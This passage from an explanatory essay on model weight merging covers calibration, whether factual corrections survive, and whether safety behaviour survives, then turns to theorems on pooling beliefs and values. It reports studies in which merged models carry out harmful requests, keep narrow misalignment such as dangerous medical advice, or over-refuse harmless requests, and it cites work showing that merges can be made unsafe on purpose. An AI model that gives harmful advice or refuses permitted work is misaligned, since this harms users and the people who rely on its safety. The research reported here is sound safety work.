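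They also tried uneven averages of two versions whose rules overlapped. As the weights moved from one parent to the other, one rule replaced the other fairly suddenly, and the model almost never used both at once. If facts behave like these rules, a merge of contradictory parents might jump from one belief to the other at some mixing proportion instead of shifting gradually through 50%. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) extends this work to image models and draws the same distinction between shared knowledge, which merging preserves, and unshared knowledge, which suffers interference.

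A more recent study, *Will it Merge?*, comes closer to examining individual beliefs. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on 1,931 multiple-choice questions about people, places and works, and it got 824 wrong. For each wrong answer, they trained a separate adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page, which corrected 639 of the answers. They then merged each adapter with random selections of the others and counted how often the merged model kept the correction.

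Some corrections survived every merge and others almost none, a much wider spread than chance would produce. The best predictor of survival was the gap in probability between the original model's top answer and the right answer, and corrections with smaller gaps lasted better. The length of the update and the difficulty of the Wikipedia text predicted little. The other adapters in the merge also mattered little, since the most durable corrections survived whatever they were merged with.

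Dilution would explain this pattern. Suppose the original model gives 0.4 to a wrong answer, and training multiplies the ratio of right to wrong by 16. If the right answer started at 0.3, the ratio goes from 0.75 to 12. If it started at 0.1, the ratio goes from 0.25 to 4, so both corrections work. Averaging with three unrelated adapters then leaves a quarter of each change in the logits, which reduces the factor of 16 to its fourth root, 2. The ratios become 1.5 and 0.5, so the right answer remains more likely than the wrong one only in the first case.

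If this is right, merging tends to lose the corrections that the starting model most needed. Rahamim and colleagues found the same pattern in 81 adapters for whole tasks, where merging lost more on tasks the starting model had been worse at. Giving more weight to the adapters for those tasks helped preserve them, with little harm to the rest. More elaborate merging methods don't necessarily help with single facts. In tests with a Qwen model, plain averaging produced more durable corrections than TIES, and TIES produced more than KnOTS, a method designed for adapters.

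*Unconstrained Model Merging for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (2024) merged a DeepSeek model for programming with one for maths and looked at questions on which the two parents disagreed. When only one parent solved a maths problem, the merged model usually solved it too, but this wasn't true of programming problems. These disagreements reflect differences in skill, so the results may not be strong evidence of how merging affects conflicting factual beliefs.

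The experiment we need would take fairly little compute. Researchers could invent some companies, train two versions of a model on incompatible facts about them, and measure the probability the merged model gives to each version's answer and to the starting model's original guess. They could also vary the learning rates to see whether the merged model gives more probability to the answer from the version with the longer task vector. Comparing the results with a geometric pool of the two versions' answer probabilities would show how accurate the linear approximation is.

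### Can merging restore calibration?

Developers turn a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant by training it further on instructions and preferred replies. This tends to make it overconfident. Hu and colleagues measured the effect on MMLU-Pro in seven models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Calibration error was 0.02 to 0.07 in the base models and 0.33 to 0.66 in their instruction-tuned versions. Accuracy changed by only a few points, rising in some models and falling in others. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

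They then merged each base model with its own tuned version. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B:

| Share of tuned model (λ) | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | Instructions followed | Hard maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
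| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

At λ = 0.4, the merged model is more accurate on the exam than either parent, and its calibration error is less than half the tuned model's. Hu and colleagues call such points sweet spots. They found them in both families and in Llama 3.1 8B, with larger accuracy gains in larger models. Their main results use averaging that follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but for this model a straight line gave almost the same numbers.

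But λ = 0.4 works well only on the exam. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a minimum length, the merged model succeeds about half as often as the tuned one. It also solves far fewer of the hard maths problems. For this model, λ = 0.9 looks like a better compromise, since it removes a fifth of the calibration error and lowers the other two scores by only about one point each. But that setting doesn't suit every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the calibration error on MMLU-Pro from 0.191 to 0.064, but instruction-following fell from 73.0% to 39.2%. Moving towards the base model can also weaken the effects of safety training.

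Calibration improves about as much as one would expect from going halfway back to the base. The merge at λ = 0.5 has a calibration error of 0.265, and the midpoint between the parents' errors is 0.279. The gain in accuracy is more surprising. Hu and colleagues offer no formal theory of it, but if the merge approximates a geometric pool, accuracy may improve simply because the parents make partly different mistakes. Pooling their outputs would then work about as well but take twice as much compute to run.

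The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number. Choosing that number requires questions with known answers. Hu and colleagues point out that temperature scaling can't improve accuracy, because it never changes which answer is most probable, and that merging at a default of λ = 0.5 needs no such questions. However, a model merged at that setting still has eleven times the base model's calibration error. Anyone who needs trustworthy probabilities and has some questions with known answers should recalibrate whether or not they merge.

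Merging helped with a task where the right answer is a spread of opinions. SimBench tests how well a model predicts the way groups of people divide over a question. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned model (higher is better).

### Why overconfident parents merge best

Yoshida and colleagues found that overconfident parents produced more accurate merges than well-calibrated ones. They changed the confidence of their image classifiers with label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct label a probability of, say, about 0.9 instead of 1. Without smoothing, the parents were overconfident. A little smoothing made them well calibrated, and more made them underconfident. The more smoothing the parents had, the less accurate their merge was.

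The losses were large, although heavy smoothing hardly affected the parents' own accuracy, which stayed at about 90%. This table shows the average accuracy over the eight tasks for several merging methods:

| Merging method | Overconfident parents | Underconfident parents | Underconfident parents after DisTaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | 70.4% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| TIES | 74.0% | 54.5% | 68.7% |
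| TSVM | 83.3% | 60.7% | 81.5% |
| Iso-CTS | 81.0% | 72.5% | 69.0% |
| WUDI | 85.5% | 38.0% | 73.8% |

DisTaC makes the parents more confident before the merge. It trains a copy of each parent to match the original's outputs on unlabelled images, but divides the copy's logits by 10 before comparing them, so the copy has to produce logits ten times as large to match. Without the division, the copy is much more confident than the original and still ranks the answers in nearly the same order. In these experiments, 500 training steps were enough. DisTaC helped every merging method in the table except Iso-CTS.

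Dilution probably accounts for much of this. Suppose the starting model is undecided between two labels, and a specialist has learned to favour the right one with log-odds of 8. Averaging its weights with those of seven other specialists leaves log-odds of about 1. If the other seven together push the answer 0.5 the wrong way, the right label still wins. A more cautious specialist with log-odds of 2, a probability of 0.88, would be left with 0.25, and the right label would lose. Overconfidence therefore helps a specialist's answer survive the merge, provided that making the other specialists more confident about their own tasks doesn't strengthen their interference just as much. *MAGIC* gives some support for that assumption, since it found that a task vector has its largest effects on inputs similar to the ones it came from.

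Yoshida and colleagues also give a more mathematical explanation, in which a training penalty for overconfidence pulls each task vector away from the one that would classify best. They derive a loss of performance that appears when such vectors are added.

The two studies are compatible because merging reduces confidence in both. Hu and colleagues merged a tuned model with its own starting point, which weakened a single task vector without interference from other specialists. If the tuned model gives an answer a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.6, the geometric pool gives it 0.92, and the answer still ranks first. The tuned model was overconfident, so lowering its confidence improved calibration. Yoshida and colleagues merged specialists in different tasks, where the same loss of confidence left correct answers vulnerable to interference. They also judged the merges by accuracy,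 while Hu and colleagues mainly sought better calibration.

Yoshida and colleagues therefore advise merging overconfident parents and then applying temperature scaling to the merged model. It is also better to recalibrate after pooling than before when combining repeated samples from one model. One temperature may not be enough for a merge of several specialists, because dilution and interference can affect each task differently. An engineer who knows which task a question belongs to could fit a separate temperature for each task, using questions that were not used to choose λ.

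## Do a model's values survive weight merging?

Training can teach a model to refuse to help with a crime, and merging can weaken or strengthen that habit just as it changes factual beliefs. When researchers ask whether a model's values survive a merge, they usually measure one or more of these:

- Harmful requests: how often the model carries them out or refuses them. Jailbreak tests disguise the request to get past the refusal.
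- Harmless requests: how often the model answers them.
- Toxicity: how the model handles hateful statements.
- Hazardous knowledge: how many questions about dangerous subjects the model gets right.
- Broad misalignment: how often the model gives harmful or hostile answers to everyday questions, according to a judge that is usually another model.

These measures fall well short of capturing values in the fuller sense. Someone who cares about other people's safety can tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous, and can act sensibly in situations nobody prepared them for. A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. Hazardous knowledge isn't a value, since a toxicologist can have plenty of it and still care about safety. By the standard Smolin and Wilder applied to beliefs, a value should predict many kinds of behaviour, but most studies of merging measure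 only one or two.

A damaged model can also look safe. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one merge of three 13-billion-parameter models solved only 6.2% of a set of simple programming problems. The paper omits that merge's safety scores because a model that can't follow instructions rarely gives a useful answer to a harmful request.

### Can one bad parent spoil a merge?

In an early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that a merged model could take on a parent's misalignment along with its expertise.

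Their remedy applies to merging methods that use example data to choose how much weight each parent gets. They generated harmful requests with suitable refusals, along with questions from each specialist's field, and chose the weights using both. The weights are therefore chosen to preserve safety as well as the specialists' skills. This presumably protects best against the kinds of harm that the examples cover.

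Later measurements suggest that the subtitle is a little too strong. Ma and colleagues merged the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which carried out 21.5% of harmful requests, with a programming specialist that carried out 61.25%. The merged model carried out 38% when they added the task vectors and 45% when they used TIES. Both figures are close to the parents' average of 41%, so the less safe parent made the merge worse without dominating it. But a merge can also be less safe than either parent. Using TIES to merge two Mistral 7B models, which carried out 54.75% and 46%, produced a model that carried out 62%.

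Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, found that the other parent matters a great deal. They used models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical model's adapter either with the financial one or with a harmless one, and measured how much of the broad misalignment remained:

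| Share of the second adapter | Qwen2.5 14B, second also misaligned | Qwen2.5 14B, second harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, second also misaligned | Llama 3.1 8B, second harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 25% | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

(The figures for two misaligned adapters are relative to the weighted average of their separate rates.)

The linear approximation from the last section explains the general pattern. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer with log-odds of −6 (a probability of 0.25%), and bad training adds 6, which raises the probability to 50%. Averaging with a harmless model keeps half the change, so the log-odds fall to −3 and the probability to 5%. Averaging with a second model whose training also added 6 keeps the probability at 50%.

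So dilution moves a merge back towards its starting model, and whether this is good depends on how safe that model is. Zhou and Rodolà's adapters started from instruction-tuned models that already behaved well, so dilution removed the misalignment. Ma and colleagues' specialists started from base models, so the safe parent's refusals were also a change that merging could dilute. Hammoud and colleagues' warning is most relevant in the second case.

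However, broad misalignment disappeared faster than the narrow harm that the models had trained on. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the Qwen merge, the merged model kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad behaviour on medical questions. Across four misaligned models and seven mixing proportions, the narrow harm lasted significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad misalignment lasted significantly better in none. A merged model could therefore pass a check that uses only general questions and still give dangerous medical advice.

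These results come from merging adapters, and merging whole models might give different ones. The test of broad misalignment also has only eight questions, although Zhou and Rodolà sampled many answers to each. A human annotator agreed with the AI judge on 90% of 62 sampled answers, so the judge's ratings seem reasonable.

### When refusal survives and judgment doesn't

Merging two safety-trained models can produce a model that keeps only one parent's kind of safety. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model. They trained one to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3, and the other to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two with equal weights, using four methods: plain averaging, SLERP (averaging along an arc), TIES, and DARE-TIES,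 which randomly discards some of the fine-tuning changes before applying TIES.

| Model | Grades harm correctly | Refuses disguised harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
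| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merges kept most of the refusals and lost most or all of the ability to grade harm. They also refused 19 to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the starting model.

Random guessing among four grades would score 25%, so a model that scores 0.6% is probably refusing to give a grade or answering in some other form. The test therefore can't rule out that the merged models still recognise harm to some extent but no longer express it as a grade.

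Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the refusal specialist's weights having moved much further. In each layer, its task vector was four to five times as long as the grading specialist's. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so overall they didn't push the model in opposite directions. But TIES favours larger changes, and where individual weights did conflict, the refusal specialist's change prevailed 73.5% of the time. Plain averaging halves both vectors, but the refusal vector is still at least twice as long as the grading vector was before the merge.

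The length came partly from the amount of data, since the refusal specialist trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading specialist on about 9,000. To test this, the researchers retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples, which reduced the number of large weight changes about fortyfold. On its own, the new specialist refused 77% of disguised harmful requests. Merging with DARE-TIES now gave the opposite result, with 20% of grades correct and only 29.2% of harmful requests refused. But plain averaging still got 10.5% of grades correct and refused 58.8% of harmful requests, and TIES still lost the grading ability almost completely.

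So size is only part of the explanation. Refusal was probably also easier to achieve, because the starting model already refused more than a quarter of the harmful requests but almost never gave a correct grade. Rahamim and colleagues similarly found that factual corrections survived merging better when the starting model had been nearly right. A more direct test would shorten the original refusal vector to the length of the grading vector before merging, which Choudhary and colleagues leave to future work. They also tested only one small model and one pair of skills.

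The explanation also doesn't fully account for Zhou and Rodolà's results. They scaled their harmless adapters to the same length as the misaligned ones, so the misaligned adapters had no size advantage before merging. Misalignment still almost disappeared when a misaligned adapter was merged in equal shares with a harmless one, but it survived when two misaligned adapters were merged.

Still, as with beliefs, a longer task vector can help a behaviour survive a merge, whether or not the behaviour is good. If a developer trains a model on 30 times as many examples of refusal as of careful judgment, a merge with equal weights will still favour refusal.

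*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) gives an example where this helps safety. The study merged several specialist models, one of which had learned to refuse harmful requests. With 4-billion-parameter models, plain averaging never produced a refusal rate above 25%, but TIES reached 68.5% when the specialists had trained for three times the baseline duration. Models merged with the greedy recipe rarely refused, possibly because the recipe excluded the safety specialist for lowering accuracy.

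Merging can also fail to produce abilities that training on both sets of data would create. Zhou and Rodolà examined models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One was trained on classification and another on questions about system prompts, and neither extracted a secret word from the model under study more than 9.5% of the time. A model trained on both tasks succeeded 23.7% of the time, but no merge of the two specialists exceeded 12.6%. If good judgment about harmful requests comes from learning to recognise harm and to refuse it in the same training, merging a model that learned one with a model that learned the other may not produce it.

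### Is the base model a floor for safety?

Hu and colleagues, who merged instruction-tuned models with their own base models to improve calibration, also checked what this did to safety. They used ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are better, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge on which lower scores are better. In this table, λ is again the share of the tuned model:

| λ | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B, WMDP |
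|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Merging in only a 10% share of the base model (λ = 0.9) removes most of the tuned models' advantage on ToxiGen. For Gemma, this setting looked like a good compromise on calibration and following instructions, but it loses about two-thirds of the improvement in the toxicity score. Qwen loses all of its improvement at the same setting.

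Hu and colleagues argue that a merge between the base model and the tuned model must be at least as safe as the base. They reason that the merge adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model.

Their own results don't quite fit the second claim. Every Qwen merge scored below the base model on ToxiGen (57.8 to 59.3, compared with 60.3), though the difference is small and could be noise. On WMDP, every Gemma merge showed more hazardous knowledge than either parent, as did the Qwen merges from λ = 0.4 upwards. This is less surprising, because WMDP is an exam, and Hu and colleagues also found merges that beat both parents on ordinary exams.

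A larger problem is that neither ToxiGen nor WMDP measures whether a model carries out harmful requests. At λ = 0.9, the Gemma merge followed instructions almost as well as the tuned model and far better than the base. A model that follows instructions well but has lost much of its safety training could be more useful to someone with bad intentions than a base model that often ignores requests. The experiment doesn't show how large this risk is.

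The argument is more convincing as a claim about what publishing a merge makes possible, because someone with both public models and some technical skill could make the same merge in minutes. But the argument doesn't help a company decide whether to replace its assistant with a merge, because its customers were using the tuned model, not the base. It also doesn't apply if the base model is secret.

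The ToxiGen scores may not be a reliable measure of the models' toxicity. Hu and colleagues describe the test as measuring toxicity in generated text, but its creators designed the dataset for detecting hate speech. Gemma's score also stays at 43.2 or 43.3 from λ = 0 to 0.5, which is odd because the model changes in many other ways. These models may have given the same answer to every item, in which case the score would be weak evidence of how toxic they are.

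### Methods for protecting safety

The simplest way to keep a merged model safe is to include a safe model in the merge. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues averaged the task vector of a specialist in a technical field with one from safety training, and report that this made the specialist safer while keeping it useful. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* compared merging models trained on different safety data with training one model on all the data. Merging improved safety across six languages by up to 10%, but not every merging algorithm helped.

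Other methods change only part of the model. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model that may have lost some of its safety through further training, which can happen even when the training data is harmless. It uses cosine similarity to identify layers that have moved away from safe behaviour, merges each one with the corresponding layer of a safe model, and leaves the rest unchanged.

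Ma and colleagues' method, LED-Merging, works on individual weights:

1. Locate: use example questions to estimate how much each weight matters for safety, maths or programming.
2. Elect: for each specialist, select the weights that matter in both the specialist and the starting model.
3. Separate: if two or more specialists need to change the same weight, leave it as it was in the starting model.

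TIES would pick a winner in the third step, while this method applies neither change. To see how much the separation contributes, Ma and colleagues merged two Mistral 7B models with and without it:

| Model | Harmful requests carried out | Grade-school maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| General parent | 54.75% | 50.2% | 9.7% |
| Maths parent | 46.0% | 75.4% | 27.3% |
| Merge without separation | 63.0% | 72.9% | 23.2% |
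| Merge with separation | 16.0% | 50.3% | 14.2% |

Separation made the merge much safer than either parent, but it also removed most of the maths specialist's advantage. The merge was no better than the general parent on grade-school maths, and it kept only about a quarter of the specialist's advantage on competition problems.

The method did better on programming. A merge of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with a programming specialist carried out 14.75% of harmful requests, compared with 21.5% for the instruction-tuned parent. It solved 37.8% of one set of programming problems, compared with 42.7% for the specialist. But Model Stock, an older and simpler method, did nearly as well, carrying out 17.25% of the harmful requests and solving 39.0% of the problems. The study didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the gain in safety could come from the merged model refusing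 too much.

Developers can also train the model again after merging. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, built a model by averaging the weights of several specialists. Merging alone didn't guarantee that the result would match human preferences, so Cohere then "polished" the model by training it on high-quality answers and on feedback about which answers people prefer. This extra training uses some of the compute that merging saves, but it is safer than relying on a formula to keep the right behaviour.

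### What to test after a merge

A merged model can be unsafe even if every parent passed its safety tests. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can cause this deliberately, which matters to anyone who merges models from strangers. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that we can learn about the merged model from a test of one parent only if the other parents share the tested behaviour.

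The merged model therefore needs its own tests:

- Harmful requests, both plain and disguised, in every field that any parent trained on as well as in general. General questions alone would miss the bad medical advice in Zhou and Rodolà's merges.
- Harmless requests that sound dangerous, to detect excessive refusal.
- Ordinary tasks, to check that the model isn't safe merely because it is broken.
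- Questions that require degrees of judgment, such as which of two requests is more dangerous and why.

Inspecting the weights can't replace these tests. Choudhary and colleagues identified the attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) that the grading specialist needed. The merged models still relied on 49 to 65% of those heads, yet none could grade harm reliably.

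If the merge fails a test that all its parents passed, the developer can make new merges, leaving out a different parent each time. Cohere used this method to find specialists that damaged the others' skills. It also found that small differences in style or formatting between specialists could cause this damage. To keep the specialists compatible, it added a little data from other fields to each one's training.

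The tests should use the exact merge that the developer plans to release, since a 10% change in the mixing proportion removed most of Gemma's gain on ToxiGen. Cohere could produce a new merge quickly and with little computing, but evaluating each one took a lot, and it used about 500 separate measurements to choose the final model. Detecting rare failures requires especially large tests. If a merge gives a dangerous answer to 1% of harmful requests, a test with 100 independent requests has a 37% chance of finding no dangerous answers, and it takes about 300 requests to reduce that chance to 5%.

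## Can beliefs and values be reconciled separately?

Weight merging changes a model's beliefs and values together, so engineers can't treat them differently. Keeping the models separate seems better, because a coordinator can then pool their credences in one step and their utilities (numbers that measure how good each outcome is) in another. It can then choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

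Suppose two models advise a town on whether to build a flood barrier. The barrier costs 2 units and prevents all flood damage.

| | Probability of a flood | Damage | Expected damage | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 | No |
| Model B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | No |
| Averages | 0.3 | 9 | 2.7 | Yes |

Both models advise against the barrier, but the coordinator builds it. The premise-based vote had the same defect when it led three employees to make a sacrifice that all of them opposed. The coordinator could still be right, since A might be right about the damage and B about the risk. But most people would want a good reason before overruling unanimous advice, and it's natural to look for a pooling method that never does so.

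### What the theorems prove

If the parties share their beliefs, there is a method for reconciling their values. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that maximises expected utility, as does each of its members. He showed that if the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) points out that Harsanyi's setting assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities.

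If two options have the same expected utility for each member, the group must be indifferent between them, so its own expected utility can depend only on the members'. A coin flip between two options has an expected utility halfway between theirs, for every member and for the group. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, satisfies both conditions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which matters because doubling all of a model's utilities leaves its own choices unchanged but doubles its influence on an unweighted sum.

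Economists call the requirement that a group follow its members' unanimous preferences the Pareto principle. It causes trouble once beliefs differ. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that meet these conditions:

- The group's credences depend only on the members' credences.
- The group's utilities depend only on the members' utilities.
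- If all members have the same credences, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option when every member would prefer another.

They proved that the only such procedures take the group's credences from one fixed member.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) reaches a similar result without requiring separate pooling. The group only has to act as if it had some credences and utilities. An example with two models shows why they can't compromise. Suppose model A gives a flood a probability of 0.1, model B gives it 0.5, and a prize matters only to A. A is indifferent between getting the prize if there is a flood and getting it in a lottery with a 10% chance of winning, and B doesn't care either way. The group must then be indifferent too, so it must give a flood a probability of 0.1 unless it gives A's values no weight. By the same reasoning, a prize that matters only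 to B means that the group's probability must be 0.5 unless it gives B's values no weight. The probability can't be both, so the group has to ignore one model's values and copy the other model completely.

Prizes like these, or gambles that serve the same purpose, exist whenever the parties' values are neither equivalent nor exact opposites. With more than two parties, the proof needs stronger assumptions about how much their beliefs or values differ. Without those assumptions, other solutions may exist.

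Even copying one member fails under a stricter version of the Pareto principle, in which the group must prefer an option if at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. If the copied member is indifferent, the group is too, even when another member prefers one option and nobody prefers the other. No procedure then satisfies all the conditions. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a more general class of preferences, so allowing the group more flexible ways of handling uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either.

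### Agreement for contradictory reasons

The theorems would be less worrying if some unanimous preferences didn't deserve respect. Suppose two companies' agents, A and B, are considering a contract that depends on whether the price of copper rises. A thinks the probability of a rise is 0.9, and its company gains 1 if the price rises and loses 1 if it doesn't. B thinks the probability is 0.1, and its company has the opposite stakes. Each agent expects its company to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so both want to sign. But their average probability is 0.5, and their average utility is 0 whether or not the price rises, so the pooled expected gain is 0.

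Mongin called this spurious unanimity. The agents disagree about the facts and about which outcome is better, and the two disagreements cancel out. If they had the same credence in X, at most one of them would want the contract.

Gilboa and colleagues give a more drastic example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to dying and 0 to calling it off, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. The average utility of a duel is −2 whoever wins, so a group that averages their utilities should call it off, whatever probabilities it uses.

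The same thing can happen when agents choose a voting rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters support a proposal and the others oppose it, but every voter thinks more than two-thirds of the group is on their side. They unanimously adopt a two-thirds rule because each side expects to win under it.

The flood barrier is a less clear case. Both models oppose it, A because it thinks a flood is unlikely and B because it thinks the damage would be small, and neither accepts the other's reason. I would not want a town to treat their agreement as two independent arguments against building the barrier.

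### Which agreements should the group respect?

Mongin argues in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the Pareto principle gets its appeal from the idea that people have the final say about their own values. This idea doesn't extend to facts, because evidence can show that a unanimous factual judgment is wrong. The principle should therefore not apply to preferences that depend on disputed facts.

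Gilboa and colleagues turn this into a weaker condition, which requires the group to respect unanimous indifference only between options whose outcomes depend on events to which all members give the same probability. The condition doesn't apply to the flood barrier, the copper contract or the duel. They prove that a group that maximises expected utility meets the condition exactly when its utilities and its credences are each a weighted sum of the members'. If further conditions rule out negative weights, the group's credences are a linear pool of the members' credences. The group can therefore combine beliefs and values separately, provided that it may sometimes overrule a preference that all members share.

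Surprisingly, a condition about shared beliefs determines how to pool conflicting ones. The proof starts from events to which all members give a probability of 0.5. Every member is indifferent between betting on such an event and betting against it, so the group must be too, which means it must also give the event 0.5. Because the theorem assumes that events can be divided as finely as we like, this forces the group's probability for every other event to be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

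Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, raises two objections. The first is that agreement on a probability can be spurious. Two models might both give a merger an 80% chance of raising profits, one because it expects prices to rise and the other because it expects them to fall. Dietrich therefore requires the group to respect unanimity only when the members agree about the probability of every event.

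The other objection is that the linear pool fails external Bayesianity, so the order of updating and pooling can change what the group decides. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second gentleman wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The gentlemen have different probabilities for these possibilities and different utilities, but both want to fight. They then learn that he doesn't have a better weapon. The table gives the group's expected utility for the duel, where calling it off is worth 0:

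| Pool for credences | Before the news | Group updates its own credences | Members update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the linear pool, the group's own credences imply that it should change its mind after the news, but pooling the members' updated credences leaves it opposed. Such a group can't reliably carry out a plan. Dietrich proves that if the group must also update by Bayes' rule, and there are at least three possible states of the world, it has to pool utilities linearly and credences geometrically. This extends the earlier argument for the geometric pool from beliefs to decisions. Like that argument, it covers only news that everyone receives.

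### Counting what the members decline to judge

A member with a range of credences may be unable to rank two options. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) assume that such a member judges one option at least as good as another only if the first does at least as well at every probability in the range. The usual Pareto principle takes no account of members who can't rank the options, so Kurata and Nakamura consider a second principle: if no member judges option X at least as good as option Y, the group shouldn't either.

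The new principle brings back spurious unanimity even when everyone has the same beliefs. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, while Bob gets −70 in the first and 30 in the second. Both think the probability of the first state is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, so the expected utility of the reform ranges from −50 to 10 for each of them. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, so under the new principle the group can't say so either. But their average utility from the reform is −20 in both states, so the status quo is clearly better for a group that weights them equally.

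Kurata and Nakamura prove that when members' tastes are diverse enough, a group following this principle can give weight to several members' tastes only if those members all share one exact probability. Otherwise, the group follows a single member's tastes.

The principle works much better if it applies only when members have the same tastes about the outcomes involved. Suppose the reform gives Ann and Bob 30 each in the first state and −70 each in the second. Ann gives the first state a probability of 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob gives it 0.2 to 0.3. The reform is worthwhile only if that probability is above 0.7, so neither of them can say it's at least as good as the status quo. A group that kept only Ann's most optimistic probability, 0.8, would approve it anyway. The restricted principle prevents this. Whichever probability we pick from each member's range, the group's range must include some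 weighted average of those picks. The group could use a single number such as 0.5, because it lies between any probability in Bob's range and any in Ann's. But if both had a range of 0.2 to 0.8, the group would have to keep the whole range.

This helps copies that share a goal but are unsure of the facts, because it stops a coordinator from resolving their uncertainty by discarding inconvenient probabilities. It does not help with conflicts of values, where the original principle fails.

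### Respecting every agreement

A group can instead keep the full Pareto principle and give up having beliefs separate from its values. Mongin notes that the paradox disappears if the group's utility for an outcome can depend on which state of the world occurs. The group can then add up its members' expected utilities. In the barrier example, the models' expected damage adds up to 3 (1.5 + 1.5) and the barrier's cost to 4 (2 + 2), so the group agrees with both models and doesn't build the barrier.

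However, we can't infer from the total of 3 what the group believes about floods. The total could come from a probability of 0.3 and damage of 10, or a probability of 0.1 and damage of 30. Mongin thinks leaving the probability undetermined gives up too much of the theory, since a Bayesian group should have definite credences. The group also acts on two different flood probabilities at once, so at least one of them is wrong.

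Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, applies this approach to a machine that serves two parties over time. If the parties have different beliefs, a Pareto optimal policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must shift priority towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Suppose the machine gives the two copper companies equal priority, then observes that the price has risen. It multiplies A's priority by 0.9 and B's by 0.1, so A ends up with 90% of the total. If the price had fallen, B would have had 90%. Each company initially expects to end up with 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the priority, so both prefer this to a fixed equal split.

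*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) compares the process to settling a bet. That seems fair between companies that understood the terms. It's harder to defend when the machine serves the public, because people with mistaken beliefs would gradually lose their say over values unrelated to those mistakes.

### When belief and value are the same thing

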